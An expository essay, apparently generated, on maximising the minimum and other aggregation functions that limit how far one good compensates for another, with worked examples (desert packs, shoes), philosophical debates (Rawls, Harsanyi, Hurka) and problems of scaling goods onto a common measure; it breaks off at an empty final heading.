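# Maximising the minimum and other objectives that limit trade-offs between goods

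## What it means for one good to make up for another

Options often differ in several respects at once, as when one flat is larger and another is cheaper. To rank them, we need a way to weigh a gain in one respect against a loss in another. The most familiar way is to score each respect and add up the scores, so that a gain in one can make up for an equal loss in another. Maximising the minimum is much stricter. It ranks each option by its lowest score, so improvements in other respects make no difference unless the lowest score rises too.

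### Bundles and scores

A good is anything quantifiable that is worth having under the agent's objective. Food and shoes can be goods, but so can less tangible things. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) allow goods to be any considerations a person has in mind, such as the attention she gives to each of two projects, or her own welfare and her partner's. A bundle lists the amount of each good, so (5, 5) means five units of the first good and five of the second.

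An aggregation function turns a bundle into a single score, and an objective is the score the agent tries to maximise. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone comparing flats by size, location and cost, and interprets weighing up pros and cons as adding a separate score for each attribute. With two goods in amounts x and y, the agent could instead multiply the amounts or take the smaller one, min(x, y), which is called the strict minimum.

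Suppose a traveller has to cross a desert and can take one of three packs, A, B or C, each holding some days' worth of food and some days' worth of water.

| Pack | Food (days) | Water (days) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |

A traveller who maximises the sum takes pack A, one who maximises the product takes pack C, and one who maximises the minimum takes pack B. If each day of the journey uses a day's food and a day's water, the minimum is the number of days for which the traveller has both. Pack A holds the most in total, but its water lasts only two days.

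The three functions differ over compensation, in which a gain in one good makes up for a loss in another so that the score does not fall. Under the sum, a traveller who starts at B and is left with one day of water needs nine days of food to get back to a score of 10, and a traveller left with no water needs ten. Under the product, the food needed rises faster as water falls. A traveller needs 25 days of food with one day of water and 250 with a tenth of a day, while with no water the score is zero whatever the amount of food. Under the strict minimum, no amount of food makes up for the lost water, so (1000, 4) scores 4, just as (4, 4) does.

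Giving water more weight in the sum can correct the choice of A, but it only changes the rate at which one good makes up for the other. The agent would still give up all of one good for enough of the other. If each day of water counts four times as much as a day of food, the packs score 20, 25 and 24, so the agent chooses B. With the same weights, though, a pack with seven days of water and no food scores 28, so the agent would choose it over B.

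For choices like the traveller's, only the order of the scores matters. Squaring the minimum gives 4, 25 and 16 instead of 2, 5 and 4, but B still comes first, then C, then A. Osborne and Rubinstein use the minimum and its square as an example of two formulas that represent the same preferences. The gaps between scores matter when the agent has to average over uncertain outcomes.

### Straight lines and corners

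Economists usually show such trade-offs on a graph, with food on the horizontal axis and water on the vertical axis. A line joining all the bundles that have the same score is called an indifference curve, because the agent does not mind which of those bundles it gets.

Under the sum, the bundles that score 10, such as (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), lie on a straight line. More generally, if a unit of the first good is worth v₁ and a unit of the second is worth v₂, every indifference curve is a line with slope −v₁/v₂. Under the minimum, the bundles that score 5 are (5, 5) and those directly above it or directly to its right, which form an L with its corner at (5, 5). Under the product, the curves bend smoothly and approach the axes without touching them.

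The steepness of the curve is the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that the agent would give up, per unit gained, for a little more of the other while keeping the same score. Under the sum, a little more food is worth an equal amount of water at every bundle. Under the product, the rate is y/x, so an extra day of food is worth roughly a sixth of a day of water at A, half a day at C and a full day at B. The more food the traveller already has, the less water they would give up for more. Under the minimum, a traveller at A would give up no water for extra food, but would give up some food for any extra water, however little. At the corner of the L the rate is undefined because, as Wendner explains in *Perfect complements (Leontief utility)*, calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Economists also use a single number, the elasticity of substitution, to measure how readily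 one good replaces another along a curve. It is zero for the strict minimum and infinite for a sum.

These shapes lead to very different behaviour when the agent has a budget. The course notes *Consumer Choice* describe a shopper with $40 to spend on two goods at $2 each and the score 1.5x + y. The shopper buys 20 units of the first good and none of the second, because the first is always worth one and a half times as much and costs the same. If the price of the first good rises above $3, the shopper spends the whole budget on the second instead. With the score min(x, y), the same shopper buys ten of each at the original prices and eight of each when the first good costs $3, so the price rise reduces the quantities but not the proportions.

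Left and right shoes are the standard example of goods that behave this way. Someone with two of each has two pairs. A third shoe of either kind adds nothing on its own, but one more of each makes a third pair.

Shoes go together one to one. For goods that go together in other proportions, the formula is min(x/a, y/b), where a and b are the amounts of each good needed for one unit of the result. A car needs four tyres and one steering wheel, so 40 tyres and 12 steering wheels are enough for min(40/4, 12/1) = 10 cars. It is easy to get a and b the wrong way round, because a bigger weight in a weighted sum makes each unit of the good count for more, whereas a bigger a here makes each unit count for less, since the agent needs more of them.

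Functions of this form are named after the economist Wassily Leontief, who made them the basis of his input-output analysis of the American economy in 1936. Ten Raa's encyclopedia entry *Fixed Coefficients Production Function* compares a and b to the quantities in a recipe, and notes that they can be calculated from a single observation of inputs and output. It adds that the proportions are close to fixed inside a firm, where a manager knows how many workers a machine needs, but much looser across an industry. If wages rise relative to interest rates, firms that use a lot of labour may close while firms that use a lot of machinery expand. The industry as a whole then substitutes machinery for labour, even though no firm in it has changed its proportions.

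Ten Raa calls the inputs that limit output "bottlenecks". For goods in general, the scarce good in a bundle is the one that sets the minimum, and the surplus good is the one that exceeds it. With 40 tyres and 12 steering wheels, the tyres are scarce even though there are more of them, because 40/4 is less than 12/1. Whether a good is scarce also depends on the rest of the bundle. Water is scarce in packs A and C, but food would be scarce in a pack of (2, 12). In B the two tie, so there is no surplus.

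Some comparisons need no aggregation function. A Pareto improvement gives more of at least one good and less of none, as in going from (5, 5) to (9, 5). None of the traveller's three packs is a Pareto improvement on another, since each one that has more food has less water, so the choice among them depends on the function. Even a Pareto improvement does not raise the value of every function. Going from (5, 5) to (9, 5) raises the sum from 10 to 14 but leaves the strict minimum at 5. In Osborne and Rubinstein's terms, a sum with positive weights is strongly monotone, meaning that more of any one good is always better. The minimum is only monotone, meaning that more of one good never hurts and more of both always helps.

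### Goods, persons and states of the world

The formula min(x, y) appears in at least three literatures, and x and y stand for something different in each. In the literature on Leontief functions, they are amounts of different goods that the agent has at the same time. The traveller with pack A has both twelve days of food and two days of water.

In moral philosophy, the numbers usually represent how well off different people are. Under John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a society's institutions are as good as the position of its worst-off member. If (12, 2) represents two people's incomes, nobody has both amounts. The principle favours (5, 5), as before, but now because of what people owe one another.

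In statistics and the theory of choice under uncertainty, the numbers belong to different states of the world, only one of which will occur. A farmer's crop might yield 12 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one. The expected value of an uncertain amount is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the crop's expected yield is 7. Two other crops, with yields of (5, 5) and (8, 4), have expected yields of 5 and 6. A farmer who maximises expected value therefore plants the first crop, while a farmer who looks only at the worst year plants the one that yields 5 in both. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave the worst-case rule its general form. He worked with losses, so his rule minimises the maximum loss, which is equivalent to maximising the minimum gain if losses are treated as negative gains. He thought the rule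 reasonable, in general, when the probabilities of the states do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

An agent could also maximise the minimum over time, by making the worst day of a life as good as possible. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) as a study of goods located in time as well as in people and states of nature.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how closely the uses of the worst-case rule are connected. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, reads Rawls as moving directly from a rule about possible states of the world to a rule about persons. Rawls imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. If they follow the worst-case rule, each of them has to judge every society as though certain to end up at the bottom of it, and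 the difference principle follows. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the rule for fairness and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things", and set out to defend the first without relying on the second.

The distinction matters because the best-known objections to maximin come from the other two settings, and not all of them apply to goods. In Harsanyi's most famous example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so the worst-case rule forbids it, however unlikely the crash. Harsanyi finds it irrational to let the choice depend on an event regardless of its probability. The traveller with pack A is certain to lack water, so this objection does not apply to maximising the minimum over goods.

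Another of his objections does carry over, at least in form. Against the difference principle, Harsanyi imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The principle gives the drug to the second patient because he is worse off, even though the first would gain far more from it. More generally, Harsanyi objects that the principle puts the slightest interest of the worst-off person above the largest interests of everyone else. The strict minimum gives the scarce good the same absolute priority, so it ranks (6, 6) above (5, 1000). For left and right shoes that is the correct ranking, since 995 unmatched shoes are of no use to the person who has them. If the goods were food and music, both in amounts that already kept the agent comfortable, the ranking would be much harder to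 defend.

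## Deciding whether the goods should make up for each other

Food is no use to the desert traveller without water, because staying alive takes both. Someone with no friends can still learn, but many people would think it a poor life however much that person learned. The first limit on compensation comes from how bodies work, and the second from a view about what is worth having. A designer needs to know which of these reasons for a limit applies, if any.

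### Means to a single end

The traveller wants food and water in order to cross the desert. The objective contains only one good, days of travel, and it is simplest to count those days directly.

Taking the minimum of the supplies gives the same answer only while the facts stay the same. Suppose the traveller can swap a day's food for a day's water at a village on the route. Pack A, with twelve days of food and two of water, is then the best of the three, because the traveller can turn it into seven days of each. An agent that still maximised the minimum of the starting supplies would choose pack B, whose minimum is five days.

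People want other goods, such as knowledge, friendship and music, at least partly for their own sake. Facts about survival don't determine how far one of these goods makes up for another.

It can be hard to tell whether a good belongs on the list in its own right. The philosopher Thomas Hurka counts friendership among the best things in life, but he explains its value by the pleasure, knowledge, achievement and virtue it brings. In a review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life*, Kraut objects that a person could have all four and still be lonely. He imagines someone who knows a great deal of physics, has organised world-changing projects, does many good works and enjoys it all. Kraut thinks it would be odd to tell this person that friendship would add nothing to what he already has. If Hurka is right, a designer can leave friendship off the list because enough of the other four goods will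 make up for its absence, but if Kraut is right, it needs its own entry.

### The well-rounded life

Hurka also gives a detailed argument for limiting compensation between goods that people want for themselves. In 1987 he argued that balance among a person's excellences gives a life "an intrinsically desirable shape", and that this holds for modest lives as well as Leonardo da Vinci's. His central idea is that the relative value of one more unit of each good depends on how much of each the person already has. Someone with a lot of knowledge and little friendship gains more from a little extra friendship than from a little extra knowledge.

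Support for limiting trade-offs between goods comes mostly from comparing lives. In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Hammerton describes an exceptional moral leader who has little time for knowledge, art or close relationships, and a second person who does moderately well in all four areas. If both lives contain the same total quantity of goods, anyone who simply adds up the goods has to call the lives equally good, but Hammerton finds it intuitive that the second is better for the person living it. Hurka holds that a well-rounded life can be better even if its total is smaller.

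This is a much weaker limit than the strict minimum. One function with the property Hurka describes adds the square roots of the amounts, √x + √y. Under it, (25, 25) and (100, 0) both score 10, so a life with only one of the goods needs twice the total to do as well. At (100, 1), a small addition to the first good is worth only a tenth as much as the same addition to the second. But enough of the first good can still make up for having none of the second. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, accepts that under balancing, a life with an immense amount of pleasure and no knowledge or achievement could in theory be ideal. He expects only that, for most people in most circumstances, the best life available will contain a mixture.

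Hammerton thinks it plausible to prefer the balanced bundle (5, 5) to (3, 8), although its total is lower. He takes no stand on whether anyone should prefer (5, 5) to (5, 10), which is a Pareto improvement on it. The strict minimum ranks (5, 5) above (3, 8) and treats (5, 5) and (5, 10) as equal. It never penalises extra amounts of a good, though some other ways of rewarding balance do.

Kauppinen (2009), in *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, proposes adding up a person's capacities, with weights for their importance, and then subtracting the distance of each capacity from the average. He applies this to Angela, a diplomat invented by the philosopher Dan Haybron, who at 62 can either retire to Tuscany or take one more demanding post. Kauppinen scores three capacities out of 100 and gives them weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.8. If Angela carries on working, her lifetime scores are (80, 50, 20), for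 a weighted sum of 186. The average is 50, and the distances from it add up to 60, which leaves 126. If she retires, her scores are (60, 50, 37), for a weighted sum of 169.6. The distances add up to only 24, which leaves 145.6, so retirement is better. (Kauppinen's own figure is 144.6, because of a small slip in the subtraction.)

However, the formula can lower a life's score when one capacity improves and the others stay the same. A life of (50, 50, 50) scores 165. If the third capacity rises to 80, the weighted sum goes up to 189, but the average is now 60 and the distances from it add up to 40, so the score falls to 149. Kauppinen notices a milder version of this problem, that such improvements may bring only a minor benefit, and suggests subtracting only the shortfalls below the average. With that change, the score rises from 165 to 169.

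For two goods with weights of 1, Kauppinen's original formula comes to x + y − |x − y|, which is twice the smaller amount. The formula therefore ranks bundles strictly by their minimum, even though the penalty looks like a mild correction to the sum. It is worth trying any penalty for imbalance on a few simple bundles before adopting it.

### The dilettante objection

A common objection to valuing balance is that it favours dilettantes, who do many things and none of them well. In reply, Hurka distinguishes how good a life would be from whether a person can achieve it. People who spread their effort thinly often accomplish little in anything, which he calls the dilettante's disadvantage. Concentration has drawbacks too, and sometimes a person gains more by branching out. Hurka concludes that the best life open to most people is moderately specialised, though balance remains an ideal.

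To see how this works, suppose a scientist who also likes music can choose among three ways of life. The amounts are invented.

| Way of life | Science | Music | Sum | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only science | 40 | 0 | 40 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Mostly science | 30 | 3 | 33 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Equal time | 8 | 8 | 16 | 5.7 | 8 |

A scientist who adds the amounts gives up music, one who adds the square roots keeps a little music and remains a good scientist, and one who maximises the minimum divides the time equally and ends up mediocre at both. Hurka's reply therefore works for the kind of balancing he has in mind, but it would not defend strictly maximising the minimum here. Kauppinen makes a similar point about Einstein. If Einstein had put as much effort into football as into physics, he would not have become much of a footballer and would have been a much worse physicist.

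Hammerton thinks the same goods can need different aggregation functions, depending on what we want to know about a life. How well a life goes for the person living it depends on both the quantity of goods and their balance. How meaningful it is depends on quantity alone, because a meaningful life is one that makes a mark on the world. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought nobody should wish Darwin had taken an hour a day from his science for politics or philanthropy. Darwin told one of his daughters that if he had his life again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day. On Hammerton's account, Rashdall was right about how meaningful Darwin's life was, and Darwin had good reason for regret about how well it had gone for him.

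This evidence depends on our judgements about such lives, which may reflect something other than imbalance. Hammerton's other main example is the philosopher Derek Parfit, who gave up almost everything for philosophy and took two holidays with his wife in 35 years. A referee suggested that Parfit's life seems less good for him only because we assume it contained less pleasure. In that case, his life would also come out as less good on a plain sum that included pleasure. Hammerton answers that Parfit clearly enjoyed philosophy, and that the life still seems unattractive if we suppose it was just as pleasant as a more rounded one. This addresses the doubt about pleasure, but the same doubt arises for any other good missing from the list.

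### Changing the world and being a certain sort of person

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong draws the line between adding and balancing elsewhere. He wants to reduce both poverty and existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He is content to score each goal, weight the scores and add them up. He does not mind if this leads him to work on only one of the two, because he is then working where he can do the most good.

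Armstrong also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would not want to maximise the sum of these two, because he would complain if he never read again or was never generous again. He would rather maximise a smooth minimum, a function close to the minimum in which every good still affects the result, with weights that made him very likely to do some of each. He suggests that the first pair of preferences are about the world, while the second pair are about the sort of person he wants to be.

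The contrast is familiar, but it may have another explanation. Many other people work on poverty and existential risk. Even if a good future requires progress on both, one person's effort changes the totals so little that the value of further progress on either stays almost the same. That person therefore does best by working only on whichever problem offers more per hour. However, nobody else can do Armstrong's reading for him, so if he stops, none gets done.

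If this is the reason, the agent's share of total spending matters. A government that controlled all spending on both problems could not safely rely on the same sum as a single donor, even though poverty and existential risk are both facts about the world. The donor can ignore poverty because others will spend money on it, but if the government ignored it, no one else would.

Armstrong wants to be generous and to read "over longer periods of time". The length of the period matters because in most hours a person does at most one of the two, so the minimum is zero and doesn't help them decide what to do. Over a month, the same person can do plenty of both.

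### When values add

If having one good makes no difference to what the other is worth, the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. Let V(x, y) be the value of having an amount x of the first good and y of the second, with V(0, 0) = 0. On its own, the amount x is worth V(x, 0). By assumption, it adds just as much when the person already has y of the second good, so V(x, y) − V(0, y) = V(x, 0). Therefore, V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

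The steps are sound, so whether the conclusion holds depends on the premise. Chips and ketchup are a good test. Most people would pay more for ketchup if they had chips to eat with it, so the values of the two do not add. But if you have the chips and a stranger in another town has the ketchup, the values do add, because your chips don't affect what the ketchup is worth to the stranger. Left and right shoes are the extreme case of goods that depend on each other.

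Even where the premise holds, the argument shows less than it may seem to. It shows that the values of the goods add, which is different from adding their amounts. The function √x + √y satisfies the premise exactly, because the first good contributes √x however much there is of the second. It still favours balance, since each further unit of a good is worth less than the one before. To get from the premise to a weighted sum of amounts, we also have to assume that the hundredth unit of a good is worth as much as the first. That is hard to believe of food or sleep. For goods that do not affect each other's value, then, the argument counts against the strict minimum but leaves room for the kind of balancing that Hurka defends. (Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns choices among uncertain outcomes, is a separate argument for adding.)

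Some philosophers also think that goods can be worth more together than apart. G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities says that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. Parfit suggested that knowledge without pleasure might have little or no value, that the same might be true of pleasure without knowledge, and that what is good for someone is to have both. If so, more of one would do little to make up for a lack of the other.

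The comparison fails because, as Hurka points out, the pleasure has to be pleasure in the right thing. Someone who eats delicious chocolate while reading a poem that bores them has both the poetry and the pleasure, but still lacks what Parfit had in mind. The minimum, like any function that takes only the total amount of each good, would give this person the same score as an enthusiastic reader. A designer who agrees with Parfit would do better to count enjoying what one reads as a good in itself. Hurka also doubts that these combinations support Moore's principle as clearly as people have thought. He argues that once we describe the parts properly, the value of the whole may be just the sum of their values.

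### Options with no ranking

All the functions so far rank every pair of bundles. But a person may compare two options and find no ranking between them. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, or sometimes incomparable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a choice between equally successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They do not seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this small improvement argument. Ruth Chang thinks such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, while John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better".

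The word "incommensurable" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. James Griffin also applies it to two values when even the smallest amount of one is worth more than any amount of the other. No amount of the second can then make up for losing some of the first, but the ranking is definite. If a client tells a designer that safety and profit are incommensurable, the designer should find out whether safety always takes priority or whether the client sometimes cannot say which matters more.

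*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains that incommensurability is a relation between options and does not follow from a difference between the goods. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may be able to rank every combination of them. Another shopper may have no preference between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and still have none after a slight improvement to the first bundle. No single score, whether a minimum or a sum, can represent the second shopper's preferences, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

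When an agent maximises a minimum, the change used in the small improvement test has to raise the minimum. The bundles (5, 9) and (9, 5) both score 5, and changing the first to (5, 10) leaves them tied. This tie is not a sign of incommensurability, because (5, 10) is no better than (5, 9) for such an agent. Changing (5, 9) to (5.1, 9) is an improvement, and it breaks the tie.

Where no ranking exists, software can still remove any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, and leave people to choose among the rest. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance each organ travelled, and left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers. But such a list does not show which choices are hard.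 Wang notes that it could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, although nobody would hesitate between them.

### Questions to ask about a pair of goods

Before choosing a function, a designer can ask four questions about any two goods. The example here is a school that divides its timetable between mathematics and music.

1. Are both goods means to some third thing? If the school only wants to get its pupils into a college that demands a pass in each subject, a high mark in one cannot make up for failing the other. The school could simply count admissions.
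2. Does having more of one good change what the other is worth? If mathematics lessons are worth the same to pupils with and without music, the values add, although the first music lesson of the week may still be worth more than the fifth.
3. How much of each good depends on this agent? If nearly all the pupils learn an instrument at home, the school can drop music without leaving them with none.
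4. Does a small improvement settle a close choice? If the head teacher cannot decide between two timetables, and still cannot when one of them gains a slightly better music room, no single score will reproduce her judgement. The designer should probably show her both timetables and let her choose.

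## Measuring the goods on a common scale

Two days of water is less than twelve days of food, because both amounts are measured in days. If a pack holds six kilograms of food and four litres of water, we can't say which amount is smaller until someone decides how much food counts as equal to a litre of water. Friendship and knowledge don't even have obvious units. An agent that maximises a minimum must therefore judge when an amount of one good counts as equal to an amount of another, and this judgement often determines what it chooses.

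### Counting water in half-days

Suppose a supplier starts to label the desert traveller's water in half-days, but still labels the food in days. The labels on packs A, B and C now read (12, 4), (5, 10) and (8, 8). The contents haven't changed, but the minimums are now 4, 5 and 8, so an agent that maximises the minimum on the labels picks C instead of B. The products all double, to 48, 50 and 64, so C still has the highest. The sums are 16, 15 and 16, so A, which used to lead, now ties with C.

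The agent can correct for the new labels by maximising min(x, y/2), which gives 2, 5 and 4 again. But the agent cannot tell from the numbers alone that they need correcting. If the weather turned cool and the traveller needed only half as much water, (12, 4), (5, 10) and (8, 8) would be the correct numbers of days, and C would be the best pack.

Environmental indices have the same problem. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* compares pollution in the Netherlands in 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, an apparent improvement. But phosphorus matters because it over-fertilises soil and water, and a ton of nitrogen has about a tenth of the same effect. If we state the phosphorus as an equivalent amount of nitrogen, the figures are 3,060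 and 3,100 kilotons, and the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers' product, falls whichever way we measure phosphorus.

For harms, the counterpart of looking only at the smallest number is looking only at the largest, which also depends on the units. In the original figures, the largest number is the one for phosphorus, which rises from 306 to 310. If phosphorus is measured in tens of kilotons, its figures become 30.6 and 31, and the largest number is then the one for sulphur dioxide, which falls.

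### What each function needs from its measures

*Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) classifies scales by how much of each scale is a convention. On a ratio scale, such as mass, only the unit is a convention, so we can multiply every value by the same positive number. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the zero is also a convention, so we can add a constant too. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. A city that grades its air from 1 to 5 could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23. A comparison is meaningful if its truth does not depend on which acceptable version of the scales we use.

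The table shows how four changes of measure affect the choice among the traveller's packs.

| Measure | Best by sum | Best by product | Best by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of each | A | C | B |
| Water in half-days | A and C | C | C |
| Only food beyond the first four days | A | A and C | C |
| Logarithm of each amount | C | C | B |
| 2 to the power of each amount | A | A | B |

Maximising the minimum requires the levels of the two goods to be comparable. If they are, applying the same increasing function f to both measures doesn't affect the choice, because min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)). The same change can affect the choice when we maximise the sum or the product. If we replace the amounts with their logarithms, the sum ranks the packs as the product of the original amounts did, so the choice switches from A to C. If we replace each amount x with 2^x, the product ranks the packs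 as the original sum did, so the choice switches from C to A.

This makes the minimum well suited to rough grades. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, compare the pairs (3, 5) and (1, 8), whose averages are 4 and 4.5. Relabelling 3 as 4 and 5 as 7 keeps the order of the grades but changes the averages to 5.5 and 4.5, which reverses the ranking. The minimum ranks the first pair higher both times. Marichal and Mesiar also describe every continuous function whose rankings never change under such relabelling, that treats all the goods alike, and that gives a bundle of equal grades that same grade as its score. Each of these functions returns the grade at a fixed place in the order, such as the smallest or the second smallest. With two goods, the only such functions are the minimum and the maximum.

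The grades have to share one scale, though. A school might grade both mathematics and music from "weak" to "excellent" without deciding whether "good" means the same in each. We could then relabel each subject's grades separately, and Marichal and Mesiar show that a continuous score that gives meaningful comparisons can depend on only one of the subjects.

The sum needs comparable units, but each good can have its own zero. If we count only the food beyond the first four days, every pack's sum falls by four, so the order stays the same. Maximising the minimum now selects C instead, because the change lowers each pack's food count relative to its water count.

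The product needs a true zero for each good but no common unit, since doubling all the water figures doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. For ratio scales with unrelated units, the only continuous functions whose rankings don't depend on the units are products of powers, such as x²y. Choosing the exponents is still a value judgement. When they are equal, doubling one good makes up for halving the other. Welsch points out that the elasticity of substitution is then one, which may be higher than a policymaker thinks right. A designer who wants to allow less compensation has to compare the goods directly.

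The same requirements apply to comparisons between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, maximin requires comparisons of how well off different people are, while adding up welfare requires comparisons of their gains and losses. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that without either kind of comparison, no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Some rules do meet them when either kind is allowed.

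### An exchange judgement in another form

One attraction of maximising the minimum is that it doesn't require deciding how much knowledge a friendship is worth. But someone still has to choose a and b in min(x/a, y/b), where x and y are the amounts of the two goods, and the ratio of a to b determines the proportions the agent aims at.

Suppose someone has twelve free hours a month to divide between reading and volunteering. If the scale treats an hour of volunteering as equal to an hour of reading, the minimum is highest with six hours of each. If it treats an hour of volunteering as equal to two hours of reading, the best division is eight hours of reading and four of volunteering. If it treats an hour of volunteering as equal to five hours of reading, the best division is ten and two. Changing the scale therefore trades volunteering for reading, even though nobody has stated an exchange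 rate between them.

If the objective is a sum, an analyst can find the scales by asking what exchanges a person would accept. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, imagine a student choosing a sports car. He is willing to pay €17,500 instead of €16,500 if the car's acceleration time falls from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds. The analyst repeats the question from 29.2 seconds, then from each new answer, and the student answers 28.9, 28.7 and 28.5. Each step is worth €1,000 to him, although the steps shrink from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds. At the slow end, the whole second between 31 and 30 is worth only one step to him. These answers give price and acceleration a common unit of value, which is enough for a sum, but the analyst still can't tell from them which price is as good as which acceleration time.

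The same questions would not work for someone who cares only about the minimum, because no discount would make up for a loss of speed when speed is scarce. A better question is at what point more of one good alone stops helping. A traveller with five days of water might answer that extra food helps until there are five days of food too, which puts the corner of the L-shaped curve at (5, 5). One answer is enough if the right proportions stay the same as the person becomes better off. Otherwise, the analyst has to repeat the question at several levels.

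### Scaling by need

A natural choice for a and b is the amount of each good that the agent needs. The traveller's "days' worth", for example, divides each supply by a day's requirement. A score of 1 then means that the agent has just enough of whichever good is scarcest, and the scale does not depend on which packs are on sale. Governments can use targets similarly. Welsch describes a Dutch index that divides the figure for each environmental problem by an official target.

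However, Welsch argues that the choice of such reference values is always partly arbitrary. Halving the target for one good doubles its scaled amount, so the agent is less likely to treat it as scarce. It is hard to say what the subsistence level of music or knowledge would be. Scaling by needs also equates amounts of the goods at only one point. Even if we agree on how much water and how much friendship is enough, three times that much water need not be equivalent to three times that much friendship.

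### Scaling by the best and worst options

Another method sets the worst available amount of each good to 0 and the best to 1. It requires a list of the options but no theory of needs. Among the traveller's packs, food runs from 5 to 12 days and water from 2 to 5, so the scaled bundles are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.43, 0.67) for C. The agent chooses C because A and B each score 0 on one good. B scores 0 for food even though five days of food may be plenty.

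The method can also exaggerate small differences. If every flat on a shortlist is between 20 and 21 minutes from work, that one minute spans the whole scale, and the agent treats it as equal to the price difference between the cheapest and most expensive flats.

A similar objection arises when each scale measures how well off a person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Daniel Hausman's doubts about treating everyone's best outcome as equally good. One person may be satisfied with cheap food and another only with caviar, and it is not obviously fair to call them equally well off when each gets what they want.

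The scale also shifts when the options change. If the shop adds a pack D with one day of food and twelve of water, food ranges from 1 to 12 days and water from 2 to 12. B then scores 0.30, C scores 0.20, and A and D score zero. Adding D makes the agent switch from C to B, even though it would never take D.

If there are only two options and each is better in one good, the method always scales the bundles to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both score zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between (5, 5) and (4, 1000), and also between (5, 5) and (4, 6).

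With three goods, a sum can at least choose between two such options, but its choices may be circular. Welsch gives invented figures for three pollutants in three successive years: (2, 6, 3), (4, 4, 4) and (1, 5, 5). If we compare two years at a time and rescale for each comparison, the sum reflects only which year was worse for each pollutant. Two of the three pollutants rise from the first year to the second, and two rise from the second to the third, so pollution seems to get worse each time. Yet two of the three are lower in the third year than in the first, so the third year also seems less polluted than the first.

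Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that any method which sets its scales from the available options can produce such cycles when the agent adds the results. They prefer to set the scales once, over all the options the agent might ever face. They admit that this is much harder in practice, because the agent has to know roughly where each option stands among all the possible ones. A simpler remedy is to fix the end points of each scale in advance, as the Human Development Index does, though someone then has to choose them.

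Some rules use a scale that depends on the available options. *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) examines rules that measure each person's welfare against the most they could consume if they alone decided. One of its axioms requires choices to stay consistent when the options change, but only where everyone's maximum is equal both before and after. Some bargaining solutions scale each party's gains by the most that party could get.

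### Scaling by spread

A third approach uses the spread of all the options, since the best and worst may be unusual. It usually subtracts the average amount of a good from each option's amount and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far amounts typically lie from their average.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal spread for an agent who is unsure which moral theory is true and adds up the theories' verdicts, weighting each by the theory's probability. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If both theories are scaled to the same range, a lie is as bad on the first as ten billion lives of agony on the second, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. Equal spread reduces the influence of theories that put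 almost every option into one of two groups, as the theory about lying does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the method could also help a government weigh people's wellbeing against the environment.

Their argument for equal spread concerns giving each theory equal influence on a sum, so it does not carry over directly to the minimum. Subtracting the averages treats the average amount of one good as equal to the average amount of the other. If every pack in the shop has plenty of food and hardly any water, an average pack would count as balanced, even though its owner would die of thirst.

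Spread also depends on how we count the options. With one of each pack on the shelf, C scores −0.12 and B scores −1.16, so the agent takes C. With seven identical copies of B, B scores −0.49 and C scores −0.58, so the agent takes B. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong compares five methods and finds that only scaling by best and worst is unaffected by duplicates. He also worries that equal spread can make the scales depend on details that matter to none of the goals being combined, such as the colour of ink used in a proposal.

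### How exact the scales must be

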